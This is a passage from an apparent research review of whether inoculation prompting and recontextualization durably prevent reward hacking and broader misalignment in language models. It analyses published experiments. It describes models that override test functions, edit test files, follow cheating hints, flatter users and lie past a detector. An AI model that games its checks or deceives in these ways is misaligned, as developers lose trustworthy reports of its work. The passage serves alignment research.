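The formula from the same paper predicts how much the protection should weaken if the model's understanding of the prompt doesn't change. In the invented example with a strong request to hack, training raises hacking by 10 points with the prompt and by 8 points without it, from 10 to 18 percent. Hacking without the prompt should then stay at 18 percent, however long the run lasts. If it rose to 50 percent instead, k, the ratio of the unprompted change to the prompted change, would be 4. Wichers and colleagues expected k to lie between 0 and 1 in many settings, so a rise that large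 would suggest that the model no longer treats the prompt as the reason to hack. Testing the model with and without the prompt at several points in the run would show whether this is happening.

The choice of model may matter too. The Reddit setting and the main version of the coding setting both start from the base version of Qwen-2-7B, which had no instruction tuning. None of the inoculation prompts made this model hack before training, so it had little understanding of them to begin with. A model that already follows instructions well might keep understanding the prompt for longer, but Wichers and colleagues did not report testing this.

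Longer training could also make results look better when the model is tested without the training prompt, since irrelevant prompts suppressed traits more in Riché and Warncke's larger datasets. Scores on that test may therefore stay steady over a long run even as the behavior grows stronger when the prompt is present.

### Recontextualization over repeated updates

Most of the recontextualization experiments were short. In two settings, Azarbal and colleagues sampled many answers from GPT-4.1 mini, kept the ones that scored highest on the flawed measure, and fine-tuned the model on them once. In the sycophancy setting, they trained Qwen3-8B-Base in three rounds of generating, selecting and fine-tuning. The recontextualized model's answers were about as good as the normally trained model's and less sycophantic. The conference version of *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without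 Modifying the Specification* also reports less gaming in a setting where a model can overwrite the function that tests its code.

In a longer experiment, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B for about 300 steps with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward model, based on a lie detector that caught 70 percent of lies, learned to score undetected lies highest, honest answers next and detected lies lowest.

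Azarbal and colleagues tried three pairs of generation and training prompts: honest then neutral, honest then lying, and neutral then lying. All three pairs produced a higher true reward, which counts any deceptive answer as zero, than using a single prompt throughout. One single-prompt run told the model to lie during both generation and training, which amounts to inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning. It did no better than training with a neutral prompt. In an online discussion, a team member suggested that the lying prompt made lies more common in the first place, which offset some of the protection.

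The team later found that many answers had contributed nothing to training. GRPO ignores some updates when an answer's probability has changed too much since the model generated it, and the team had calculated this change across two different prompts, which pushed those answers outside the allowed range. Results were comparable when the team reproduced this effect in standard training or used random prompts for recontextualization. Much of the benefit in this experiment may therefore have come from weaker training, and its 300 steps amount to fewer steps of ordinary learning. The team now recommends a different calculation.

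These results compare finished models, so they do not show whether deception was still rising at step 300. Azarbal and colleagues list the method's effectiveness over many steps as an open question. They worry that the model may come to behave the same way under both prompts. The strict prompt would then no longer produce better answers, and recontextualization would become ordinary reinforcement learning. They saw no evidence of this in their experiments.

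They did see some loss of instruction following, which could be an early step toward it. At the start of the lie-detector experiment, only about 25 percent of the model's answers were deceptive, but in the versions trained under the lying prompt, every answer came with an instruction to lie. The model could learn from this mismatch to ignore instructions. In the sycophancy setting, recontextualized models scored about 2 percent lower than normally trained ones on a test of following precise instructions.

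*Vili Kohonen's Shortform* discusses a direct comparison with inoculation from the recontextualization paper. Inoculated models found hacks sooner and kept hacking at relatively high rates, while prompts that steered the model away from hacking often suppressed it completely. Kohonen cautions that the samples were small and the paper gives few details.

### How often the model hacks, and how far misalignment spreads

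A model can keep hacking without becoming misaligned in other ways, so whether inoculation appears to work can depend on which of the two an experiment measures. In the reinforcement learning runs by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, inoculation prevented most of the broader misalignment, but according to Kohonen, the model still hacked almost half the time even when the test prompt told it not to. Kohonen concludes that developers should use inoculation to limit how misbehavior generalizes, and prevent hacking itself by steering the model away from it during training.

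In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) measured only hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. The environment checked each solution by calling run_tests(), and the model could pass by supplying its own version of that function. Before training, the model almost never tried this. Without any intervention, it learned to do so after about 80 to 100 of 200 GRPO steps. By the end of training, it hacked about 79 percent of the time on held-out problems. In another 14 percent of cases, it solved the problem correctly but still tried to replace the test function.

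The team tested several inoculation prompts in three runs each. One prompt told the model that its sole objective was to pass the tests, another asked it to look for flaws in the environment, and a third described the loophole. After training, some models rarely hacked without the prompt, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that combined the sole-objective instruction with the description of the loophole protected best, but it also reduced coding performance the most. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), a later paper on the same coding environment, adds a medical conversation task that partly rewards sycophancy. Like the earlier work, it stresses how much results vary between runs.

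Part of this variation could come from timing. A model that finds the loophole at step 40 has 160 steps left to practice it, while one that finds it at step 120 has 80. If inoculation weakens with practice, the first model should hack more when the prompt is removed. Plotting the hacking rate without the prompt against steps since discovery would test this.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) report a much cleaner result in *Countdown-Code*. Their model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but it can also pass by editing the test file or changing the problem. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 15,600 worked examples, of which 1.2 percent happened to contain hacks. Reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt then raised its hacking rate to 96 percent. With an inoculation prompt that described how to override the test, the model hacked almost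 every time during training but almost never after the prompt was removed. Qwen3-8B behaved the same way.

The protected model's rate of genuinely correct solutions fell early in training and only partly recovered. When Khalifa and colleagues instead removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data, hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and the model solved about 78 percent of problems, the best result of any method they tried. They take the gap between the protected model's hacking rates with and without the prompt as evidence that the behavior depends on the prompt. If so, the protected model has learned the hack in full, and similar prompts might bring it back.

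It is unclear why inoculation worked more consistently here. It may have helped that there was one simple exploit and the prompt described it exactly, but the benchmark by Wong and colleagues also had a single loophole, and describing it did not always prevent hacking. The two experiments also used different models, tasks and starting points.

| Experiment | Hacking with the inoculation prompt | Hacking after its removal | Broader misalignment |
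|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Model learns to hack | Almost 50 percent, even when told not to hack | Reduced by 75 to 90 percent |
| Wong and colleagues | All but one run learn to hack | From low to almost complete, depending on the run | Not measured |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Nearly 100 percent | Almost none | Not measured |
| UK AI Security Institute | All runs learn to hack | Not reported | No clear reduction |

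The last row refers to an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce the Anthropic result with open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained models with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters on difficult programming problems that allowed three hacks, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Most of the models learned to hack, but broader misalignment was inconsistent.

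In their inoculation experiment, they trained Olmo-7B six times, each time with a different addition to the system prompt. The additions ranged from asking the model to hack to telling it that hacking was misaligned. Every model learned to hack, soonest when the prompt asked for it and latest when the prompt discouraged it. Contrary to Anthropic's result, misalignment was highest with the inoculation prompts on two tests that Jose and Stastny also used, the blackmail scenario and the one about framing a colleague.

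The experiment provides only weak evidence against inoculation because there was little broader misalignment to prevent. In the team's main run with the same model and similar settings, misalignment was between 2 and 3.5 percent on three tests and 18 percent on the colleague test. If 2 in 100 answers are misaligned without protection, a 75 percent reduction leaves an average of 0.5 in 100, and a small test would easily miss that difference.

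Low rates cannot explain the result on the colleague test, where the same reduction would bring 18 percent down to 4.5. But results on that test vary widely between runs. In another part of the study, two otherwise identical Olmo-7B runs scored 65 and 39 percent. The inoculation experiment had only one run per prompt. When a reader asked about the results, Golechha and colleagues agreed that the low rates and fairly wide error bars made it hard to conclude much.

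Jose and Stastny did find a benefit with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, and five runs per condition. Their inoculated models hacked but showed about as little broader misalignment as models that never learned to hack. Model size, the number of runs and how much misalignment there was to prevent could all help explain why the results differ. None of these experiments compares short and long training with the same inoculation prompt, so they do not show whether the protection weakens as training continues.

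### Why a flat curve may not show durability

Even a long reinforcement learning run may contain little further learning. GRPO scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same prompt. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes an answer more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

The table uses the rewards and group size from Wong and colleagues. A correctly formatted answer earns 0.5, and passing the tests earns another 3. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model either hacks successfully or makes an honest attempt that fails.

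| Hacks among 16 answers | Average reward | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | None in the group | 0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 3.31 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 3.50 | 0 | None in the group |

If four of the 16 answers in a group are hacks and the rest are honest failures, training makes hacking more likely and honest failure less likely. If all 16 are hacks, every answer earns the average reward, so every advantage is zero and the group does not change the model. The same happens with a mixture of hacks and honest solutions that pass, because both earn the same reward. In these cases the advantage formula would divide zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant or, as Golechha and colleagues do, skip the group.

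If a model hacks in every answer from step 100 onward, it learns almost nothing more from the reward. Similar results in tests without the prompt at steps 100, 500 and 1,000 would therefore be weak evidence that the protection lasts through 900 steps of training. If the training includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, the weights may still change, but the penalty pulls the model back toward its original behavior and does not put further pressure on the protection.

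Inoculation makes this problem worse because it helps the model find the hack sooner. The inoculated model's rewards all become equal earlier than the unprotected model's, so it receives fewer updates that reinforce hacking. This may be part of how inoculation protects a model. Two runs with the same number of steps can therefore differ greatly in how much hacking they reinforce. A better measure of training length would count only the groups with unequal rewards.

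All the experiments that report protection are exposed to this problem to some degree. The models trained by Khalifa and colleagues hacked nearly 100 percent of the time with the prompt, and Jose and Stastny's reached about 100 percent within 24 steps. In most of their tests, Golechha and colleagues deliberately chose a version of the model from just after hacking peaked. These choices suit a study of what happens when a model learns to hack, but we can learn little from them about what happens if learning continues.

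Learning can also resume after a plateau. In several long runs without inoculation, Golechha and colleagues saw the reward collapse to nearly zero, and then the model learned to hack again, more reliably than before. They do not know why. In an inoculated run, a second round of learning like this would test the protection again, as would new problems with different loopholes. An evaluation during the first plateau would miss both.

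### Does it matter which prompt produced the hack?

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a co-author of the paper by Wichers and colleagues, has suggested why inoculation may work differently in on-policy and off-policy training. Anthropic's reinforcement learning runs succeeded with general prompts that permitted hacking, but supervised fine-tuning seemed to need prompts that described the misbehavior closely. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* reports an extreme case where the only successful prompt borrowed heavily from the instructions used to generate the training data.

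Mallen argues that in on-policy training, an otherwise well-behaved model that hacks under an inoculation prompt probably does so because of the prompt. Rewarding the hack should then strengthen the link between the prompt and hacking, so removing the prompt should remove much of the hacking. In off-policy training, the prompt may have little to do with the misbehavior in the data. For example, if the prompt asks the model to hack the tests but the training answer insults the user, the prompt does not explain the insult, and the model may learn to insult users in general.

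The same argument raises a concern about recontextualization. If the model hacks under a prompt that discourages hacking, something other than permission must have caused the hack, so adding permission afterward may not tie the behavior to the new prompt. A member of the recontextualization team questioned how this would work, since the original prompt affects the training update only through the answer.

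Mallen agreed but replied that different prompts may lead to different hacks. Suppose the model usually overwrites the test file under the permissive prompt and hard-codes answers under the strict one. On-policy training would reward overwriting, which the permissive prompt already encourages, so it would probably increase that prompt's influence. Recontextualization would reward hard-coding under the permissive prompt, which does little to encourage it, so the model may become more likely to hard-code answers under any prompt.

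Another participant noted that when a model hacks against instructions, it may write in its reasoning that it knows it should not but will anyway. Training on that reasoning could teach defiance as well as hacking, even if the new prompt permits the hack. The participant added that recontextualization has still had positive effects so far.

The evidence for Mallen's argument is mixed. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that adding permission to finished episodes gave no protection, which fits the argument. But Wong and colleagues trained their models on-policy, with the inoculation prompt present while the models wrote their answers, and some still hacked freely without it. Azarbal and colleagues found that recontextualization reduced misbehavior most, relative to standard training, when the test prompt encouraged misbehavior. This suggests that their models learned to resist permission to misbehave,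 a benefit that does not depend on tying hacks to a prompt.

Mallen suggests combining the two approaches by having the model write its answers without the inoculation prompt, but rejecting any answer the model would be too unlikely to give with the prompt. This would keep the model from discovering hacks too quickly, while ensuring that the prompt could plausibly explain the hacks that remain.

Even if Mallen is right about on-policy training, the protection may weaken during a long run. At first, the model hacks because the prompt invites it to. After many rewarded hacks, it might hack out of habit, and further rewards would then do less to strengthen the link between hacking and the prompt. Researchers could check for this by measuring, at regular intervals, how much the prompt raises the probability of a hack. If that difference shrinks because the model hacks more often without the prompt,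 the protection is weakening even though training still uses the prompt.

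## What happens when an inoculated model later meets the same bad data or reward without the prompt?

Fine-tuning an inoculated model again on the same bad data, but without the prompt, brings back much of the misalignment. In the one published experiment that measured this in detail, the inoculated model was still clearly less misaligned than a model trained on the data for the first time. No published experiment appears to have tested the equivalent for reinforcement learning on a flawed reward.

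### Training again on insecure code

He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on the 6,000 insecure-code examples from Betley and colleagues. Without a protective prompt, this training made 29.5 percent of the model's answers misaligned. They inoculated a fresh copy of the model by training it on the same examples with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They then trained this copy on the examples again without the prompt.

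The later stage went through the 6,000 examples up to three times, so the result at 18,000 examples comes after three full passes. At several points, the team asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, 100 times each. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer for alignment from 0 to 100, and scores below 30 counted as misaligned.

He and colleagues gave the same later training to the original GPT-OSS-20B and to copies that they had first made misaligned with insecure code and then repaired. One repair was ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples of safe answers. Another was PEARL, the team's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model to recover from partly misaligned answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, with the standard deviation across three runs for the two main models.

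| Later insecure-code examples | Inoculated model | Original model | Safety fine-tuning | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.43 ± 0.96 | 1.45 ± 0.23 | 3.83 | 1.02 |
| 2,000 | 9.33 ± 2.18 | 13.31 ± 1.48 | 7.21 | 1.15 |
| 6,000 | 11.50 ± 2.48 | 19.11 ± 1.77 | 10.48 | 1.42 |
| 12,000 | 13.51 ± 2.92 | 24.21 ± 2.25 | 11.41 | 1.65 |
| 18,000 | 16.23 ± 3.31 | 26.52 ± 2.50 | 14.82 | 1.67 |

The inoculated model's rate almost tripled within 2,000 examples, then rose more slowly. It ended close to the rate for ordinary safety fine-tuning, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. PEARL held up far better than either.

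### How much protection was left?

Relative protection is the percentage by which inoculation lowers the misalignment rate compared with some unprotected model:

relative protection = 1 − (rate of the inoculated model / rate of the comparison model)

Before the later stage, the natural comparison is the model trained on the insecure code without a prompt. That model scored 29.5 percent and the inoculated model scored 3.43 percent, a relative protection of 88 percent. After the later stage, the study's only unprotected comparison is the original model. Relative to that model, the protection was 30 percent after 2,000 examples and 39 percent after 18,000.

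The comparison model changes between these figures, so they do not show a single decline from 88 to 30 and back up to 39. The inoculated model had already been trained on a first round of insecure code, while the original model had not. A developer who has to use flawed data in both stages would want to compare the inoculated model with one that went through both stages without protection. He and colleagues do not report the unprotected model's rate after the second round of insecure code. The last column below assumes that it would have stayed at 29.5 percent.

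| Later insecure-code examples | Protection relative to the original model given the same later data | Protection relative to the unprotected model, if its rate stayed at 29.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not meaningful | 88 percent |
| 2,000 | 30 percent | 68 percent |
| 6,000 | 40 percent | 61 percent |
| 12,000 | 44 percent | 54 percent |
| 18,000 | 39 percent | 45 percent |

By the end of the later stage, the remaining protection is around 40 percent in both comparisons. The results differ early in that stage, when the original model had not yet had time to become very misaligned. If more insecure code would have pushed the unprotected model above 29.5 percent, the last column understates the protection.

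The evidence that some protection remained is stronger at 18,000 examples than at 2,000. At 2,000, the inoculated and original models differ by 4 points, and their one-standard-deviation ranges almost touch. At 18,000, they differ by more than 10 points, and the ranges are far apart. The four later rows come from checkpoints of the same training runs, so they are not independent of one another.

The absolute rates also depend on the grader and the questions. When He and colleagues had three other models grade the original model's answers after 2,000 examples, the rates ranged from 19 to 48 percent, compared with 13 percent when GPT-4o-mini graded them. The safety-tuned model finished at 10.4 percent on 48 other questions, compared with 14.8 percent on the main eight. The team did not include the inoculated model in either check, or in another that varied the later stage's learning rate.

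The later stage was also fairly short. At 128 examples per update, 2,000 examples took about 16 updates and 18,000 took about 141. One pass through the data in the protected stage took about 188 updates, each on fewer examples. With only one model and one dataset, it is unclear whether the curve would level off below the original model's or eventually meet it.

### A possible second experiment

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) may have run another re-exposure test in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, but their two descriptions of it conflict. They inoculated Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B while training them on separate datasets of harmful advice about extreme sports, finance and medicine. On the sports data, the inoculated models were almost never misaligned in clean evaluations. When the team restored the inoculation prompt, the three models gave misaligned answers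 28.9 to 40.4 percent of the time.

The experiment also had a control version, which the team calls "IP+Control" in some places and "Control-IP" in others. In an online post about the work, Gautam and Shah describe it as a test of how long inoculation lasts. According to the post, they continued training the inoculated model on the same harmful data, with a neutral system prompt that named only the subject, such as sports advice. They expected misalignment to rise both with and without the prompt. The paper's appendix instead describes a model fine-tuned on the harmful data under a neutral prompt, and does not mention starting from an inoculated model.

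The results don't show which description is right. Gautam and colleagues write that the control had a "comparable gap" between its clean and wrapped misalignment, but they give the rates only in a plot. They also tried 17 other system prompts, including paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and personas such as a professional athlete. With these prompts, the control was about as misaligned as a model trained with no protection.

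If the control started from the inoculated model, this second result would mean that more training on the harmful data removed whatever benefit inoculation had provided under those 17 prompts. If it started from an ordinary model, the result only shows that a neutral prompt does not inoculate, which Tan and colleagues had already found. The name "IP+Control" favors the first reading, since the other versions with "IP+" in their names all continue from the inoculated model. But the team presents the result as a replication of Tan and colleagues' placebo finding, which favors the second.

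Even on the first reading, a low misalignment rate on the clean test would be hard to interpret, because the later training used a neutral system prompt and the clean test used none. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* showed that, for ordinary system prompts, such a mismatch can reduce measured misalignment on its own. The later training could therefore have made the model misaligned mainly when the neutral prompt is present.

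### Which explanation of inoculation do the results fit?

If the inoculated model had learned the misalignment but showed it only with the prompt, it should have become misaligned faster than the original model. If it had learned little misalignment, both models should have become misaligned at about the same speed.

In the experiment by He and colleagues, the inoculated model became misaligned about half as fast as the original. Its misalignment rate rose by 5.9 points over the first 2,000 examples and by 12.8 points over the whole later stage, compared with 11.9 and 25.1 points for the original. Its average alignment score fell by 15 points, compared with 34 for the original. For both models, just under half of the total increase in misalignment came in the first 2,000 examples, so there is no sign of an early jump that would suggest stored behavior was returning.

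This counts against a strong version of conditionalization, in which the model has fully learned broad misalignment and needs only a small push to show it everywhere. But the less-pressure explanation doesn't predict a slower rise than the original model's, so something else probably contributed.

One possible explanation is that the inoculated model had already learned to write insecure code without the prompt, as Tan and colleagues' models had. The later examples would then change its weights less and have less effect on its answers to unrelated questions. The model would look resistant to misalignment mainly because it had little left to learn about the code. Knowing how often the models wrote insecure code during the later stage would help to test this, but He and colleagues do not report it.

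A slow return of misalignment does not prove that a model never learned it. The safety-tuned model had certainly learned broad misalignment, because it started from the model with the 29.5 percent rate. Yet its misalignment rose by only 11.0 points in the later stage, slightly less than the inoculated model's. The comparison is imperfect, since the 500 safety examples also gave the safety-tuned model direct practice at answering open-ended questions well.

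The changed-meaning explanation could also account for part of the slower rise, if the model learned in the protected stage that writing insecure code is weak evidence about its character and still treated it that way without the prompt. Checking this would also require knowing how often the models wrote insecure code.

Other experiments do find misalignment that appears when the inoculation prompt is used. In work by Gautam and colleagues, the inoculation prompt for the sports data told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless outside of sports. The test questions were general, so a model that simply followed this prompt should have answered them well. Misalignment rates of 29 to 40 percent therefore suggest that training had tied broad misalignment to the prompt. Testing a model without this training on the same prompt would strengthen the evidence.

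Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found something similar in three newer models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced the written inoculation prompt with a new token that users cannot type, then removed the token before testing. On the sports data, typing a written description of the bad behavior no longer brought back much misalignment. The harmful behavior returned when they put the token back, so the models had kept it. They tested only prompt-based attacks, and removing the token does not stop later training from teaching the behavior under ordinary prompts.

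A model could behave badly when given a particular prompt and still be slow to show that misalignment in other contexts, if later training on code mostly changes how it writes code. Nobody has tested whether a single model does both. He et al. did not test their inoculated model with its training prompt restored, either before or after the later stage, so we cannot tell from their results whether the later training spread an existing behavior, taught a new one or did some of both.

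### Later reinforcement learning on a reward the model can exploit

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have further trained an inoculated or recontextualized model with reinforcement learning on an exploitable reward under ordinary prompts. *Inoculation follow-up work*, a set of planning notes, lists inoculating a model before reinforcement learning as one of three ways to combine the two. The notes suggest that such a model might never learn to hack, and rate this option as the most likely to give a positive result. Companies may have relevant data of their own. Africa and Holmes note that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in some of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

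The closest published experiments keep a protective prompt in place during reinforcement learning. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, the system prompt listed known hacks. One version asked the model to hack at every opportunity and called this "helpful, aligned behavior" in that setting. Every rewarded hack therefore came with an explanation in the prompt, which ordinary prompts in a later stage would not provide.

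In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents that described bad behavior as confined to a special mode. They later used reinforcement learning to reward the model for harmful advice, with a system prompt telling it that it was in that mode. They compared this with ordinary inoculation prompting, also keeping the prompt present throughout.

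| Experiment | Training before the reinforcement learning | Prompt during the reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | Fine-tuning on data with 1.2 percent hacks, unprotected | Ordinary in some runs, inoculation prompt in another |
| Jose and Stastny (inoculation runs) | No protected stage | Inoculation prompt |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Documents about a special mode | Prompt that places the model in that mode |
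| The missing test | A protected stage | Ordinary |

Using the fine-tuning results to fill this gap would be risky, because fine-tuning on insecure code shows the model the same bad answers however it behaves. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce a hack before training can reward it. A model that almost never hacks may therefore go a long time without being rewarded for it. But once hacks appear and receive more reward than honest answers, training makes them more common, which produces more hacks to reward.

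A simple calculation shows how low the starting hacking rate has to be. Suppose each training step samples 256 answers and the run lasts 200 steps (both numbers are invented). The table shows how many hacks to expect if the rate doesn't change.

| Hacking rate at the start | Expected hacks in 200 steps | Average wait for the first hack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 512 | Less than 1 step |
| 0.1 percent | 51 | About 4 steps |
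| 0.01 percent | 5 | About 39 steps |
| 0.001 percent | 0.5 | About 390 steps |

If inoculation lowered the rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, it would delay the first hack by only a few steps. At 0.001 percent, a run of this length would more likely than not contain no hacks. A typical clean evaluation cannot distinguish these cases, because even at 0.1 percent, 800 test answers would contain fewer than one hack on average. A model that scores zero might therefore be well protected or might start hacking almost immediately.

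Khalifa and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on data containing a few hacks can lead it to learn hacking during later reinforcement learning, though they did not use inoculation in the first stage. When they trained eight models with reinforcement learning directly, only two learned to hack. Qwen2.5-7B was not one of them, but it did learn to hack when it was first fine-tuned on that data, even though its hacking rate was still near zero when reinforcement learning began. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack after the same fine-tuning, so the effect depends on the model.

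The team also varied the share of hacks in a fixed set of 2,000 fine-tuning examples. With 5 percent hacks, Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate leveled off at about 19 percent during reinforcement learning, well below its rate when 10 or 20 percent of the examples were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80 percent in every case, but took longer to get there when the share of hacks was smaller. If inoculation works by reducing how much hacking a model learns, it might lower the final hacking rate in some models and only delay hacking in others. This is an inference, since an inoculated model may differ from one that saw fewer hacks.

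Training on flawed data with inoculation could leave a model more likely to learn hacking in later reinforcement learning than if it had skipped that data. GPT-OSS-20B gave misaligned answers 3.43 percent of the time after inoculated training, up from 1.45 percent before it. These figures measure misalignment in conversation, not hacking, but a similarly small increase in hacking would give reinforcement learning more hacks to reinforce.

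Earlier training can also steer a model toward one particular exploit. Qwen2.5-7B, whose fine-tuning data included hacks, almost always rewrote the function that checks its answer. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, instead changed the target number in the problem. If inoculation suppresses only the exploit a model has learned, it might not protect the model in a later environment with a different loophole. But Khalifa and colleagues' models also became more likely to cheat in ways they had not practiced. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the share that cheated rose from 3 to 38 percent. Suppressing a general tendency to cheat could therefore help across many loopholes, but no experiment shows that inoculation does this durably.

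The format of later tasks might also bring a suppressed behavior back. In one version of their experiment, O'Brien and colleagues rewarded both harmful advice and obedience to formatting instructions. Afterward, adding similar instructions to the test questions made misaligned answers more common. The increase was largest in the unprotected model and clear in the models trained on documents, but very small with inoculation prompting. They suggest that an inoculation prompt already accounts for the bad behavior, so the model is less likely to associate that behavior with the format. This favors inoculation prompting if later reinforcement learning uses the same kind of task as the protected stage, though the test involved no further training.

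Results also varied greatly from run to run. Models trained with inoculation prompting usually gave harmful advice only when the prompt was present, but in at least one run on the simpler task, the misalignment spread to ordinary prompts. The number of steps before a model began to learn the rewarded behavior varied widely too. A single later run in which an inoculated model doesn't hack would be weak evidence of protection, because the model might just have been slow to find the exploit.

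Recontextualization has not been tested for re-exposure, even with fine-tuning. A recontextualized model might start a later training stage with a low rate of hacking, but if that stage uses the same flawed score without the change of prompts, the advantage would last only while hacks remained rare.

A developer could also use the inoculation prompt again in the later stage, if someone knows that the reward is flawed. *Inoculation follow-up work* notes that if the data in the protected stage do not match the prompt well, the model may learn to ignore system prompts in general, which would make later inoculation less effective. In the recontextualization work, instruction following fell slightly after one protected stage. No published experiment measures whether such losses add up over several stages or weaken a second inoculation.

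## What does later training on harmless data do?

Most later training teaches things unrelated to the misbehavior that a developer inoculated against, such as mathematics, coding or helpful conversation. In the few experiments on such training, broad misalignment rarely came back in ordinary answers, but some of it survived in contexts that resembled the original bad data. Almost all of these experiments used uninoculated models. In the one small test on inoculated models, training on harmless data weakened but did not remove the misbehavior that the inoculation prompt triggers.

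### Three outcomes from the same reasoning data

He et al. took models whose misbehavior they had already suppressed and fine-tuned them for one pass over 6,000 worked solutions, half in mathematics and half in coding.

One of the behaviors was cheating on multiple-choice questions. The team had taught it to GPT-OSS-20B and the smaller Qwen3-4B with 2,000 questions, most of which included a hint pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that an MIT researcher had chosen (E). To measure cheating, they asked each model 200 new questions with and without a hint. GPT-OSS-20B switched to the hinted wrong answer on 70.3 percent of the questions it got right without a hint, and Qwen3-4B did so on 71.9 percent.

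They then suppressed the cheating with fine-tuning on honest answers to hinted questions, reinforcement learning that rewarded the correct answer, or their own method, PEARL. The table shows the cheating rate in percent before and after training on the reasoning data, with the standard deviation across three runs.

| Suppression method | GPT-OSS-20B, before | GPT-OSS-20B, after | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after |
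|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 5.9 ± 0.8 | 11.1 ± 2.2 | 3.9 ± 0.8 | 4.5 ± 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6 ± 2.2 | 12.4 ± 2.6 | 74.8 ± 9.5 | 5.2 ± 1.1 |
| PEARL | 2.0 ± 0.7 | 4.1 ± 0.9 | 1.6 ± 0.6 | 4.0 ± 0.8 |

In GPT-OSS-20B, cheating roughly doubled after training on the reasoning data, whichever method had suppressed it, but the absolute change is small. The model answered a little over half of the 200 questions correctly without a hint, so the rise after fine-tuning on honest answers amounts to about five questions per run.

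The new rates are also well below 26.1 percent, the rate at which the original GPT-OSS-20B followed hints before it was trained to cheat. The reasoning data may therefore have removed part of the suppression without reviving the trained cheating. Training the original model on the same data would help distinguish these explanations, but the published results do not include that comparison.

The opposite happened with Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning had failed to suppress its cheating and had lowered its accuracy on questions without a hint from 53.8 to 25.1 percent. After training on the reasoning data, its accuracy rose to 50.8 percent and its cheating rate fell from 74.8 to 5.2 percent. The harmless data seem to have repaired a damaged model and removed most of the cheating in the process. We can learn little from this about inoculated models, which are usually less damaged. The inoculated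 GPT-OSS-20B, for example, kept its accuracy on these questions.

The other behavior was broad misalignment from insecure code, which He and colleagues tested in GPT-OSS-20B. The version they had repaired with 500 safe answers gave misaligned answers 3.62 percent of the time before training on the reasoning data and 0.88 percent afterward. Four versions repaired with reinforcement learning or PEARL started below 1 percent, and none changed by more than about one answer in 800. The grader gives answers of unrelated code a middling score, so a model that had started writing code could look harmless. This is unlikely to explain the first version's improvement, because its average alignment score rose from 81 to 87 out of 100.

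These results do not include inoculated models. He and colleagues report the later behavior of their inoculated GPT-OSS-20B only after further training on insecure code, so we do not know how the reasoning data would have affected its misalignment rate.

The hint experiment may be more relevant to what happens when someone restores the inoculation prompt, because in both cases the misbehavior depends on a cue in the prompt. But He and colleagues had trained their models to resist the hints before training them on harmless data. An inoculated model hasn't been trained to resist its own prompt, so training on harmless data has no such resistance to weaken.

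### A small test on inoculated models

Gautam and colleagues continued training inoculated models on harmless data as a control for a repair method. They took the three models they had inoculated while training them on harmful sports advice, and trained each for one pass through 200 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers. They call this version "IP+Instruct" and say it was meant to show the effect of additional training alone.

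With the inoculation prompt restored, the misalignment rates, which had earlier ranged from 28.9 to 40.4 percent, fell only partly. The same happened, on average across the three models, after inoculated training on harmful financial and medical advice. The new rates appear in a chart without exact figures.

The harmless data weakened the trigger, which is mildly encouraging. But this stage had only one-thirtieth as many examples as the reasoning stage in the work by He and colleagues. A longer stage might remove the remaining triggered misalignment, or the rate of misalignment might level off above zero.

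It is also unclear whether the models lost some of their tendency to give harmful answers or became less responsive to system prompts in general. Testing them with a harmless system prompt, such as an instruction to answer in French, would help distinguish these explanations.

Harmless instruction data can also make an unwanted behavior more common. In another part of the study, Gautam and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-27B on 1,868 Alpaca examples, then rejected its answers 20 times in a row. By the last turn, strongly distressed language appeared in 46.7 percent of conversations about math puzzles, down from 89.3 percent before the fine-tuning. In conversations about everyday requests, the share rose from 62.4 to 78.4 percent. The effect of one harmless dataset can therefore depend on which prompts the evaluation uses. The experiment does not test whether a suppressed behavior stays suppressed,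 because nobody had suppressed this one beforehand.

### Helpful conversation after insecure code

*Conditional misalignment* describes a much longer harmless stage, but in models trained without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. A developer who discovered the misalignment late might try to fix it the same way.

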